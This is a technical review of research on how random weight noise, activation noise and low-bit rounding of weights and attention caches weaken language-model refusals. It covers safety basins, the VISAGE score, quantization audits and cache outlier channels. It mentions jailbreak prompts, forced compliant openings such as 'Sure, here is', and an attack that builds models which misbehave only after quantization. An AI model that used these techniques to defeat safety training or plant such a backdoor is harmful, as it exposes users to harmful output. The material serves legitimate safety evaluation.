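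The flat region can also contain models that are slightly safer than the original. Without its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's request), Vicuna was more vulnerable at its original weights than at some nearby points. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusal, were also sensitive to noise. Four of the six tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on the original model, and some small perturbations made them much less effective. That sample is tiny, but the result is plausible because a prompt tuned to one exact set of weights may not work on another.

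### The VISAGE score

To compare basins, Peng and colleagues proposed a score called VISAGE, for "volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation". It averages the safety margin, here 100 minus the attack success rate in per cent, over the perturbed models:

VISAGE = average of [100 − S(α)] for α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, subject to S(α) < 100.

They average the score over three random directions, having found with Llama-2-7B-Chat that three came close to the result from eight. These are the scores under different system prompts, next to the attack success rates of the unperturbed models on all 520 AdvBench prompts:

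| Model | Attack success, no noise | VISAGE, default prompt | VISAGE, no system prompt | VISAGE, Llama 2's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.38% | none exists | 81.1 | 90.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.19% | 85.3 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 1.15% | 82.0 | 64.9 | 73.7 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 2.5% | 77.4 | 73.6 | 81.6 |

The published ranking puts Llama 3 first, followed by Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, with Llama 3 using Llama 2's system prompt and every other model using its own default. The order of Mistral and Vicuna isn't very reliable, because Vicuna beats Mistral by almost 9 points without system prompts and by 8 with Llama 2's prompt. The paper also reports two scores for Vicuna with its default prompt, 77.4 and 73.3, which differ by more than the scores of Llama 2 and Mistral do.

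A bigger problem is the condition S(α) < 100. The safety margin is already zero where every attack succeeds, so the condition changes the score only if it removes those points from the average. It probably does, because if the average included them, a score of 85 would require Llama 2 to keep refusing nearly everything out to about α = 0.43, where it can no longer write fluent text.

With those points removed, VISAGE measures the depth of a basin and largely ignores its width, which users need if they want to know how much noise a model can tolerate. Suppose one model has attack success rates of 0, 0, 100, 100 and 100% at α = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and another has 0, 0, 50, 75 and 100%. The second model is at least as safe at every point, but it scores 69 and the first scores 100. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and leave measures of width and smoothness to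 future work.

The VISAGE score is meant to predict how well a model's safety survives fine-tuning, but the paper that proposed it compared only two models. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the attack success rate was 85.2% for Llama 2 and 89.2% for Vicuna, which had the lower VISAGE score. Such a small difference between two models can't establish that the score is predictive.

### How sharp is the edge?

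Twenty steps across a range of 1 put neighbouring points about 0.05 apart, which is 5% of the weights' length and roughly half the size of Kaya's 4-bit rounding error. A collapse between two neighbouring points is abrupt at that resolution, but the experiment can't show whether it is a jump or a steep slope.

With only 80 prompts, small losses of safety inside the basin are easy to miss. If noise raised the true attack success rate from zero to 3%, the test would still have a 9% chance of finding no successful attacks.

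The scoring method matters more at the other end of the curve, because Peng and colleagues used keyword matching, which counts gibberish as compliance. To check whether the perturbed models could still write, they measured the perplexity of Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary prompts and printed sample replies to a simple sum and to a request for a tutorial on making computer viruses.

| α | Reply to the sum | Reply to the harmful request |
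|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |
| −0.25 | Correct | Fluent, begins to comply |
| 0 | Correct | Refuses |
| 0.25 | Fluent, calls the question unclear | Refuses |
| 0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |

Perplexity stayed low until α passed 0.4 in either direction. Beyond that, the attack success rate is high mostly because the model is broken. But the reply at α = −0.25 shows a loss of refusal in a model that can still do arithmetic, so the basin's edge isn't only an artefact of counting gibberish as successful attacks. Measuring how much of the rise comes from lost refusal would require a judge with a separate label for incoherent text. Llama Guard 2 isn't enough, because it too may label incoherent text as harmful.

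Keyword scoring also produced the opposite error. When the team gave Llama 2's base model the chat model's prompt format, it often repeated the system prompt, and the program counted some of the repeated words as refusals.

The table shows another reason to be careful about the word "step". The replies at −0.25 and 0.25 come from the same random direction with opposite signs, and only one of them complies. This is expected for small changes, since a change that lowers a prompt's refusal margin raises it when reversed. Every prompt is also run on the same altered model, so if their margins depend on the weights in similar ways, one draw of noise can lower them all together and remove most refusals at about the same α. The earlier noise model can't produce this collapse because it moves each prompt's margin independently.

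The noise size α at which safety behaviour fails may differ between random directions. Suppose the attack success rate jumps from 0 to 100% at α = 0.15 in one direction, 0.25 in a second and 0.35 in a third. The average rate across the three is then 0% at α = 0.1, 33% at 0.2, 67% at 0.3 and 100% at 0.4. This average rises gradually even though each noisy copy of the model fails abruptly, so the curve for a single direction can make the loss of safety behaviour look more abrupt than it is on average. A developer who knows the size of the noise but not its direction needs the average to estimate the risk.

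### Whether general ability fails at the same point

Peng and colleagues argue that the basin is specific to safety. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on three MMLU subjects (abstract algebra, American history and American foreign policy) as they moved its weights along one random direction, and found that its scores changed gradually while refusal dropped sharply. If that held generally, some levels of noise would remove most of a model's refusals but preserve most of its usefulness.

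The evidence for this contrast is weak. The algebra score also peaked at α = 0.2, and the foreign policy score was slightly higher at 0.15 than with no noise. Random noise is unlikely to teach a model algebra, so these peaks probably reflect chance variation in small tests. Fluency is surely a general ability, and it held up until about α = 0.4 and then failed, much as one would expect of a basin.

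In a later study, *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen and colleagues (2025) also added Gaussian noise to the weights and found basins for general abilities as well. They call the resulting curves "most-case" landscapes because the curves describe what happens in almost any random direction, rather than in the few worst ones. In their Llama and Qwen models, safety and general ability held up and then collapsed at about the same noise level, but in Mistral, safety failed at a lower noise level.

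Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the benchmarks. A researcher can score a multiple-choice test such as MMLU by comparing the log-likelihoods the model gives each option. A damaged model's score then falls gradually and levels off near 25%, the chance level with four options. Other tests require the model to generate the answer, and a single wrong token can make that answer incorrect. Such all-or-nothing scoring can make a gradual loss look sudden, as it can with the gains called emergent abilities.

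That explanation is convincing within its limits, and it weakens both findings. Refusal rates also come from generated text, so Peng and colleagues compared a safety measure that tends to fall sharply with an ability measure that tends to fall gradually. Some of the sharpness of the basins that Chen and colleagues found for general ability may likewise come from the use of generated answers.

Peng's team scaled the noise by layer, but Chen and colleagues did not, so layers with small weights received more noise relative to those weights in Chen's experiments. If refusal and arithmetic depend on different layers, this could change which fails first. Chen and colleagues also rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, which makes the shapes easier to compare but hides how much of each ability the model had at the start.

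The results probably also depend on the model, since Mistral behaved differently from Llama and Qwen in the same study. Peng and colleagues compared safety with MMLU in only one model. General abilities seem to have basins too, and whether refusal fails first depends on the model and perhaps on the test.

### Newer measurements with three scorers

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, measured both safety and ability under weight noise, which makes the two easier to compare. They scored replies to 300 harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark in three ways: with HarmBench's classifier, with the judge Llama Guard 3, and by searching for refusal phrases at the start of the reply. The table gives the attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after 100 steps of extra safety training.

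| Model | Noise level σ | Perplexity | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | Refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Original | 1 | 10.4 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Original | 1.5 | 13.9 | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| Original | 2 | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Extra safety training | 0 | 9.4 | 6.7% | 5.7% | 7.3% |
| Extra safety training | 2 | 21.7 | 12.0% | 10.7% | 14.7% |
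| Extra safety training | 3 | 63.6 | 11.3% | 38.0% | 32.3% |

The original model degrades without a sudden jump between σ = 0 and σ = 2. Its attack success rate rises under every scorer, while its average accuracy on 11 general tasks falls from 67.8% to 59.9%. Its perplexity more than doubles by σ = 2, so the noise is substantial. Liu and colleagues conclude that safety training is fragile, but that seems too strong for the HarmBench classifier's results, in which the attack success rate rises by only 6 points.

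The paper doesn't give the unit of σ. σ can't be the plain standard deviation of the noise, because most weights in such models are a few hundredths or smaller, and noise of size 1 would overwhelm them. Without the unit, these points can't be placed on Peng's axis, and the whole range might lie inside a basin or on a gentle slope at its edge.

As σ rises from 2 to 3 (the last two rows of the table), the attack success rate more than triples when scored by Llama Guard 3 and more than doubles when scored by refusal phrases, but falls slightly when scored by HarmBench's classifier. Perplexity triples. Probably, many replies have stopped being refusals without becoming useful answers to harmful requests, and the scorers treat such replies differently. A researcher who used only one scorer would report either a sudden loss of safety or no further loss, depending on which one they chose.

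Rounding both the weights and the activations of Qwen2-7B-Instruct to 4 bits had a more extreme effect. Perplexity rose from 7.6 to 3,232, which means the text was ruined. The search for refusal phrases gave an attack success rate of 100%, while HarmBench's classifier gave 0%.

Weight noise alone did not clearly make the same Qwen model less safe. At σ = 2, its attack success rate fell from 29.7% to 24.9% as scored by the HarmBench classifier, but rose from 30.7% to 39.0% as scored by Llama Guard 3.

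### Trying to widen the basin

If safety fails when the weights move, one remedy is to train the model so that its neighbours are safe too. Liu and colleagues tried this with zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates a gradient without calculating it directly. They pick a random direction v, measure the loss f on safety examples a small distance β away on either side of the current weights, and compute

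g = v × [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β).

The weights then move a small step against g. If the loss is higher on the +v side, the step goes towards −v. Over many steps, this lowers the average loss of slightly noisy copies of the model instead of the loss at one exact setting of the weights.

They define the robustness gap as the average loss under noise minus the loss without noise, and prove that one small step of this kind reduces the expected gap. The proof assumes that ordinary training has reached a point where the gradient is zero. A step of length η from that point changes the noiseless loss only by an amount proportional to η², but can reduce the average noisy loss by an amount proportional to η, which is larger when η is small enough. The theorem does not quantify the improvement in safety, and 100 steps of ordinary training are unlikely to bring the gradient exactly to zero.

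Ten zeroth-order steps gave almost no gain under weight noise. At σ = 2, all three attack success rates were unchanged, and perplexity was the same to three decimal places. At σ = 3, two of the rates improved by a third of a percentage point, or one prompt in 300. The steps probably moved the weights too little to matter here, although they helped more when the team rounded the weights to 4 bits.

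A second version concentrated the steps on the layers where noise and rounding harmed safety most. At σ = 2, it lowered the HarmBench classifier's rate from 12.0% to 10.7%, a difference of four prompts, but the refusal-phrase rate got slightly worse. Choosing quite different layers with two standard pruning criteria gave the same 10.7%. These results therefore give little evidence that picking sensitive layers protects a model against weight noise.

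The 100 steps of ordinary safety training reduced the effect of noise more. Noise at σ = 2 raised the original model's attack success rate by 6, 14 and 15 points under the three scorers, but by 5, 5 and 7 points after the extra training. Larger refusal margins would produce this result, since the same noise would change fewer refusals into compliance, but the team didn't measure margins.

Chen and colleagues report more success with adding noise throughout training, which enlarged the basin in their experiments. The two findings are compatible, because ten small steps at the end of training are a much weaker intervention.

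### Noise in the activations

Researchers can also leave the weights alone and add noise to the activations while the model runs. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added a fresh Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ to every activation in every layer. They ran each noise level 12 times on a set of harmful instructions and scored the replies with Llama Guard 2. Their summary gives an increase in harmful output of up to 27%, though their detailed results show rises of about 30 percentage points for two Llama models. The larger of the two rises was in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

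| Noise σ | 0 | 0.0070 | 0.0075 | 0.0080 | 0.0085 | 0.0090 | 0.0095 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies | 1% | 2% | 5% | 9% | 14% | 22% | 31% |

The first 0.0070 of noise adds about one point to the score, and the next 0.0025 adds nearly 30, so the curve is threshold-like and steepens as noise increases. But its apparent shape depends on which noise levels are plotted. Shahani and Scheutz searched for levels at which the score had changed and the text was still coherent. A graph of those six levels alone would show a fairly smooth climb, whereas a graph that starts at zero shows a long flat stretch and then a bend. The measurements stop before the text breaks down, so neither graph can show whether unsafe replies would have kept increasing.

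Other models' curves had different shapes. Gemma-2-27B went from 2% unsafe replies without noise to 3% at σ = 0.90 and 16% at σ = 1.0. Qwen2-7B's rate rose from 12% to 26%, then fell to 19% at the highest noise level. Yi-1.5-6B's rate started at 30% and reached only 35%.

These noise levels can't be compared between models, because σ is an absolute quantity and models differ greatly in the size of their activations. Gemma-2-27B tolerated nearly 300 times as much noise as Qwen2-7B. Shahani and Scheutz interpret this as a sign of greater robustness, but that doesn't follow without a correction for scale.

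Liu and colleagues scaled activation noise to the standard deviation of the activations it was added to. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, noise at 10% of that standard deviation raised the attack success rate from 10.7% to 25.7%, as judged by the HarmBench classifier, with a perplexity of 15.9. Their strongest weight noise for the original model raised perplexity further, to 20.8, but the attack success rate was only 16.7%. The ordering was the same when measured with Llama Guard 3 or refusal phrases. In this model, activation noise therefore weakened refusal more than weight noise did for a given amount of general damage.

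One possible reason is that weight noise is drawn once and stays the same for every token, while activation noise is redrawn at each token. The first few tokens largely decide whether a reply becomes a refusal, so one unlucky draw of activation noise at the start could be enough to prevent a refusal. Fresh draws also affect different prompts differently, which would help to explain why the average across prompts rises smoothly instead of jumping, as it can when the weights move along a single direction.

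Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the only model in Shahani and Scheutz's tests without a stage of coherent harmful answers. As they increased the noise, it went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent text or silence. They suggest this is because its developers used reinforcement learning with an explicit reward for harmlessness. But Qwen2.5 was also pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, compared with 7 trillion for Qwen2, so comparing the two can't isolate the cause. The result also doesn't extend to every kind of damage in the Qwen2.5 family, since the smaller Qwen2.5-3B lost safety steadily as Kaya scaled up its rounding error.

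## Rounding the weights to fewer bits

Rounding to 4 bits moves a model's weights about as far as mild random noise does, but the original weights and the conversion method determine the rounding error, so everyone who converts the same model with the same settings gets the same altered copy. This error could affect refusal just as random noise of the same size would, or its particular pattern could matter.

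### Groups, scales and formats

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides each row of a weight matrix into groups. Within each group, it spaces the permitted values evenly from the smallest weight to the largest and rounds each weight to the nearest permitted value. The table shows eight weights stored at 2 bits each, which allows four values per group, first with all eight in one group and then in two groups of four.

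| Version | First four weights | Last four weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09, −0.20, 0.04, 0.16 | 0.9, −0.6, 0.3, −0.3 |
| One group of eight | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.4 | 0.9, −0.6, 0.4, −0.1 |
| Two groups of four | 0.04, −0.20, 0.04, 0.16 | 0.9, −0.6, 0.4, −0.1 |

A large weight can cause large relative rounding errors in the small weights that share its scale. When all the weights share a single group, their range of −0.6 to 0.9 puts the permitted values 0.5 apart. The first four weights span only 0.36, so three of them round to the same value, and the error vector for the four is longer than their weight vector. When those four have their own group, the permitted values are 0.12 apart and the error vector is only 18% as long as the weight vector.

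Using smaller groups takes more memory because each group needs its own step size and starting value. These two values take 16 bits each, which adds half a bit per weight for groups of 64. The default 4-bit format that Kaya tested uses groups of that size, so it takes 4.5 bits per weight, while a version with groups of 32 takes 5.

AWQ and GPTQ also store 4-bit numbers in groups, but they first run sample text through the model. AWQ finds the inputs that tend to be large, multiplies their weights by some factor before rounding, and divides the inputs by the same factor. If the factor is 2 and the rounding step stays the same, the rounding error on those weights has half the effect on the output. GPTQ rounds the weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate. Suppose two weights of 0.4 always receive equal inputs and the permitted values are 0 and 1. Round-to-nearest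 turns both weights into 0. GPTQ rounds the first to 0, adds the missing 0.4 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.8 to 1. The two weights then add up to 1, which is much closer to their original total of 0.8 than the 0 that round-to-nearest gives.

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. Its rounding formats have names such as Q4_K_M and Q2_K, in which the digit is the approximate number of bits per weight. These formats round weights in small blocks, store each block's scale in few bits too, and often keep some matrices at higher precision. They don't require sample text to round the weights.

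The resulting errors are similar in size but point in quite different directions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the norm of the default error is typically 9.3% of the norm of the matrix it alters, and the figure for GPTQ is 11.1%, but the cosine similarity between the two errors is only 0.32. The cosine similarity between the default error and the error from MXFP4, another 4-bit format, is 0.07.

Size is also a poor guide to the damage. GPTQ's error in Qwen2.5-3B had a typical length of 11.5%, almost the same as in Llama, but it broke the model, whose perplexity on harmless replies rose more than ten-thousandfold. Llama's rose by about 4%. (These are median lengths across matrices, so a few badly damaged matrices could have broken Qwen.)

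### Two opposite shifts at 4 bits

Kaya compared 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with their originals in two settings. In the forced start, the model receives one of 562 harmful requests, along with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply taken from a copy of the same model without its refusal direction. In the free start, the model receives one of 400 jailbreak prompts and begins the reply itself. The table gives the percentage-point change in compliance, as rated by the judge model.

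| Setting | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |

Only two changes are statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of prompts, up from 18.0% (+6.2 points), and Llama complied with 34.8% of the jailbreaks, down from 45.0% (−10.3 points). The 8-bit copies showed no comparable shift, so the conversion software is an unlikely cause.

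Llama's 4-bit copy complied with fewer harmful requests, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% instead of 9.5%. It refused plain harmless requests about as often as before. Kaya treats this comparison as exploratory, but it suggests that rounding made Llama more likely to refuse prompts written in that style, not necessarily better at recognising harm.

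Rounding Llama's weights seems to affect how it opens a reply. When every reply to the same jailbreaks was made to begin with "Sure, here is", the original and the 4-bit copy complied about equally often. This fits the evidence that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens. The results for Qwen2.5-3B are harder to explain. On the harmful requests, its shift was large with two forced tokens (+6.8 points) and weaker when its replies began with "Sure, here is" (+4.3). On the jailbreak prompts, its shift with that same opening was not significant (−3.3).

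Kaya chose the free-start test after seeing large effects on 200 other prompts, where Llama shifted by −14.5 points and Qwen3-4B by +10.0. Both effects shrank on the 400 new prompts, as expected when effects are chosen because they are large. Llama's effect was still clear, but Qwen3-4B's was no longer significant after correction.

### The size of the error or its pattern

These shifts might occur because any change of this size makes Qwen2.5-3B more compliant and Llama less so. To test this, Kaya calculated the rounding error E of every matrix W and made copies with matched perturbations, which are changes of the same size but a different pattern. The mirrored copy uses W − E, which reverses the error. The shuffled copies rearrange the errors within each group of 64 weights, and the Gaussian copies replace them with random noise of the same length in each row. Two further copies use half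 and twice the real error.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian error, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

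The six random copies average +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama, and the mirrored errors shift both models in the opposite direction from the real ones. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding error. That seems right, but it doesn't show that rounding errors are unusually harmful. Llama's six random shifts have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so a random change that moved it by 10 wouldn't be very surprising. The real error may just be another direction in weight space with its own effect, like each Gaussian draw. Qwen2.5-3B's shift stands out more, because its random copies vary by only about 2 points.

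Llama may also have a slight general tendency to refuse more after this kind of damage, though there are too few draws to be sure. Half the difference between its real and mirrored shifts, the part that reverses when the error changes sign, is −7.0 points. Half their sum, the part that stays the same, is −3.3 points. The shuffled copies, which keep each group's errors but rearrange them, average −4.8 points.

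The last two rows matter most for the shape of the loss. Llama's compliance changes by about −7.2 points per unit of error across the range from −1 to 2. The response is nearly linear in both Llama and Qwen2.5-3B, with no flat region where rounding is harmless. If anything, the first half of the error has more effect than the second.

This seems to conflict with the safety basins that Peng and colleagues found with random noise, but they used blatant harmful requests, which their models refused almost every time. Kaya's two settings contain many borderline cases, so a small change in the refusal margins immediately changes compliance. When Kaya gave the models plain harmful requests with no prefill, 4-bit rounding changed compliance much less, from 1.6% to 4.3% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 6.4% to 4.4% in Llama. A model can therefore have a safety basin for requests it refuses firmly, while its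 weaker refusals degrade steadily as the weights change.

If the pattern of the error determines the shift, then other 4-bit formats should shift the same model differently, and they do.

| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default round-to-nearest | 4.5 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.5 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.5 | Model broken | −5.2 |
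| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.0 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Q4_K_M shifted neither model. A higher bit count doesn't explain this, because round-to-nearest with groups of 32 also uses 5 bits per weight and shifted Qwen2.5-3B by 4.1 points. The Q4_K_M result covers only two models with one setting each, so it doesn't show that the method is safe in general.

The study has other limits. All three models are small, the replies stop at 128 tokens, and the models always pick the most probable token, unlike most deployed chatbots. The half-strength and double-strength copies, which aren't formats anyone uses, show how these two models respond to their own rounding errors. Larger models may respond differently.

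### Why the wider audits disagree

Other researchers have tested more models and formats, but without such controls. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the largest losses, from tests of 45 compressed versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The table gives the largest change in refusal for any model in each format, as measured by a judge model.

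| Format | Q8_0 | Q6_K | Q5_K_M | Q4_K_M | Q3_K_S | Q2_K | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change, in points | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 16.4 | 56.8 | 51.4 |

The GGUF results look gradual, with no sign of a sudden jump. The largest change is 2.7 points at 4 bits, 8.2 when the rounding step is about 2.1 times as wide, and 16.4 when it is about 5 times as wide. These maxima come from different models and the bit counts are approximate, so the three values can't be treated as points on a single curve.

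AWQ and GPTQ did far more damage at a nominal 4 bits. On Kadadekar's direct measure of refusal, Llama-3.2-1B lost 62 points under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ, and Phi-2 lost 55 under GPTQ. Mistral-7B lost 16 under AWQ and 12 under GPTQ. There is only one measurement per method for each model, so the decline could be gradual or sudden.

Kadadekar's and Kaya's results also conflict for Llama-3.2-3B. Its refusal rate fell 23 points under AWQ in Kadadekar's audit, but Kaya's AWQ copy was about as compliant as the original. Kadadekar tested with direct harmful requests, while Kaya used jailbreaks. Their AWQ copies probably also contain different rounding errors, because AWQ's rounding depends on the software and sample text used.

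Some audits find that rounding changes safety little. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-2-9B and five versions of Qwen3 on 313 forbidden requests. Rounding to 4 bits changed the share of harmful answers by less than 3 percentage points in every model. According to Kaya's summary, Prasad and Pal (2026) found little change at 4 bits, with some models refusing more. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested 24 settings on four benchmarks, with some human checks, and found that the effects depended on the model. Kaya reports that no method in their audit was consistently the safest.

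*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports worse results, with every method tested making models less safe. This may be partly because some of its tests generate 49 replies to each request, using different sampling settings, which can reveal rare lapses. If each reply has a 1% chance of complying, 39% of requests will produce at least one compliant reply in 49 attempts. Some of the methods also fine-tune the model while compressing it, so rounding isn't the only change.

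Audits can disagree about the effect of rounding because they use different prompts, even when the models behave alike. If rounding flips 5% of decisions at random, then on 100 blatantly harmful requests, 99 of which the original model refuses, it will turn about five refusals into answers and almost no answers into refusals, so the refusal rate falls by 4.9 points. On 100 jailbreaks, 55 of which the original refuses, it will flip an average of 2.75 refusals and 2.25 answers, so the rate falls by only half a point. Audits that use blatant requests will therefore tend to show that compression weakens refusal, while audits that use borderline ones will show small changes in both directions.

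The shrinking margins that Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama reported are part of a formula that can describe both kinds of result. As Khan and Tiwari give it, the margin after rounding is

m′ ≈ c·m + b,

with c usually below 1. Shrinking the margins by the factor c favours neither outcome, but the offset b moves them all in the same direction. If b is positive in one copy and negative in another, the first will refuse more and the second less.

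In Khan and Tiwari's own small model, b fell from −0.43 at 4 bits to −1.23 at 3. The standard deviation of the random part of the change rose steadily, from 0.43 at 6 bits to 0.74 at 5, 1.30 at 4 and 2.47 at 3. It grew somewhat more slowly than the rounding step, which widens ninefold from 6 bits to 3.

An attacker can also exploit rounding error. Egashira and colleagues (2024) built models that behave well at full precision but misbehave once their weights are rounded. Ordinary formats aren't designed to cause misbehaviour, but the attack shows how much harm a small rounding error can do if it has the right pattern.

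### Rounding the attention cache

The sharpest failures come from rounding a model's key-value cache, its working memory, instead of its weights. For every token, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The layer uses the keys to calculate how much each earlier token should influence a later one, and the values supply the information passed to the later token. The program running the model caches these lists to avoid recomputing them. In long conversations, the cache takes up so much memory that many operators round its numbers to fewer bits.

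Xu and colleagues applied round-to-nearest to the caches of eleven models, with one scale for each token's list in each layer. They tested the models on 520 blatant requests, and the table gives the percentage of original refusals that became answers.

| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 | 90.3 | 80.6 | 80.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0 | 3.7 | 51.6 | 85.5 |
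| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.6 | 4.8 | 43.7 | 98.0 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.3 | 5.4 | 20.1 | 83.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7 | 15.2 | 17.1 | 80.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.2 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 93.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 58.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 91.8 |

Models start losing refusals at very different bit widths. On a smaller set of prompts, Qwen2.5-7B lost 5 of its 18 refusals at 6 bits and 15 at 5 bits. Gemma-2-9B lost almost nothing until 2 bits. Scale helps, but not at every bit width, since Qwen2.5-72B lost 1.2% of its refusals at 3 bits and 98.4% at 2 bits.

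Mixtral's refusal rate did not fall before its own collapse at 2 bits. The model appears to decline more gradually if only the lost refusals are counted, but at 4 bits, 40 of its refusals became answers and 40 of its answers became refusals, so the rate stayed at 72.7%. At 3 bits, the rate rose to 77.5%. The changes also nearly cancelled out in Mistral-7B, which Xu and colleagues present as a case of silent failure. At 4 bits, 50 of its refusals became answers and 44 of its answers became refusals, so its refusal rate fell by just 1.2 points.

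Qwen's large collapse looks more like a general breakdown than a loss of refusal alone. With a 4-bit cache, the judge labelled 90% of its replies to blatant harmful requests as compliant and 97% of its replies to harmless prompts as refusals. A coherent model would produce these results only if it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, then complied with the harmful ones and refused the rest. More probably, Qwen's replies were largely incoherent, and the judge's labels depended on the prompt. Qwen's score on a test of following simple instructions had already dropped from 69.5% to 16.8% at 6 bits.

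Xu and colleagues have some evidence against that reading for Gemma. Two people labelled 200 replies from four models and counted garbled text as refusal. Their flip rate for Gemma at 2 bits was 92.0%, the same as the judge's, which suggests that Gemma was still giving usable help with harmful requests. But the sample had only about 50 replies per model, too few to produce some of the reported rates directly, such as 1.0% for Llama, so the check is less decisive than it looks.

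Some operators use cache formats that cause similar losses. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, one 8-bit format flipped 30.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals and another flipped 7.1%. Evenly spaced 8-bit values flipped only 0.2%. The vLLM formats use several of their bits to cover a wide range of magnitudes, which leaves fewer to distinguish nearby numbers.

### Outlier channels

Xu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to the channels of the cache, which are the separate positions in each key or value. In many models, a few channels have far larger values than the rest. Suppose one of these channels ranges from −10 to 10 and another, which helps the model refuse, ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. At 3 bits, a shared scale puts the permitted values 2.9 apart, so nearly every value in the smaller channel is rounded to the same number, as happened to the small weights in the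 eight-weight example. If the smaller channel had its own scale, its permitted values would be 0.14 apart.

The average squared error of fine rounding is the square of the step divided by 12. For a set S of channels that matter for safety, separate scales therefore remove a fraction

1 − (average of R꜀² over S) / R²

of the error, where R꜀ is the range of channel c and R is the largest range of any channel. If the safety channels have a tenth of the outlier's range, separate scales remove 99% of their error. If they are outliers themselves, separate scales hardly help.

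To find out which situation applies, Xu and colleagues round one layer at a time, pick the layer where rounding loses the most refusals, and compare the flips under shared and separate scales. Separate scales prevented all the flips from this layer in Gemma and 54.5% of them in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers predict that in some models the safety channels will be the outliers, so separate scales will prevent less than 30% of flips. None of the eleven models fell below 50%, so that half of the explanation remains mostly theoretical.

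The best evidence that 2-bit storage alone doesn't cause the collapse comes from changing how the cache is rounded while keeping it at 2 bits. Giving each block of 64 channels its own scale reduced Gemma's flips from 91.8% to 2.7%. Another method, which rotates the numbers before rounding to spread the outliers across many channels, reduced the flips to zero.

Whether refusals flip depends on where the error falls, not on its total size. KIVI, a cache format with a separate scale for every key channel, increased the squared error in Qwen2.5-7B's 4-bit cache from 0.59 to 0.78, yet reduced the share of refusals that flipped from 90.3% to 13.8%. The error's position among the layers also matters. When Xu and colleagues kept the first two of Qwen's 28 layers at 16 bits and rounded the others to 4, only 1.9% of refusals flipped.

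The diagnostic predicts the size of the benefit less well. KIVI prevented only 22% of DeepSeek-7B's flips at 2 bits, although separate scales had prevented 87.5% in the model's most sensitive layer. The paper emphasises that the diagnostic correctly predicted an improvement in all eight models tested with KIVI, but this was easy to predict because finer scales usually help.

Xu and colleagues' explanation for why some models collapse suddenly is weaker still. They argue that the collapse is sudden when safety depends on a few layers, because the model's refusal margins are then similar, and gradual when it depends on many. But Mixtral, where 19 of 32 layers were individually sensitive, jumped from 11.4% to 93.1% between 3 bits and 2, as steep a rise as Gemma's. Nearly every model failed between those two settings, where the rounding step more than doubles.

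The general mechanism should apply to weights too, since a large weight makes rounding coarser for its whole group, but the damage is limited to that group. In the default 4-bit format, one outlier affects at most 63 other weights, while an outlier in a cache with one scale per token affects every channel for that token. Outliers also tend to be much more extreme in activations than in weights. The bit widths at which caches fail are therefore a poor guide to when weights will fail, and the GGUF results above show no similar collapse at 2 bits.

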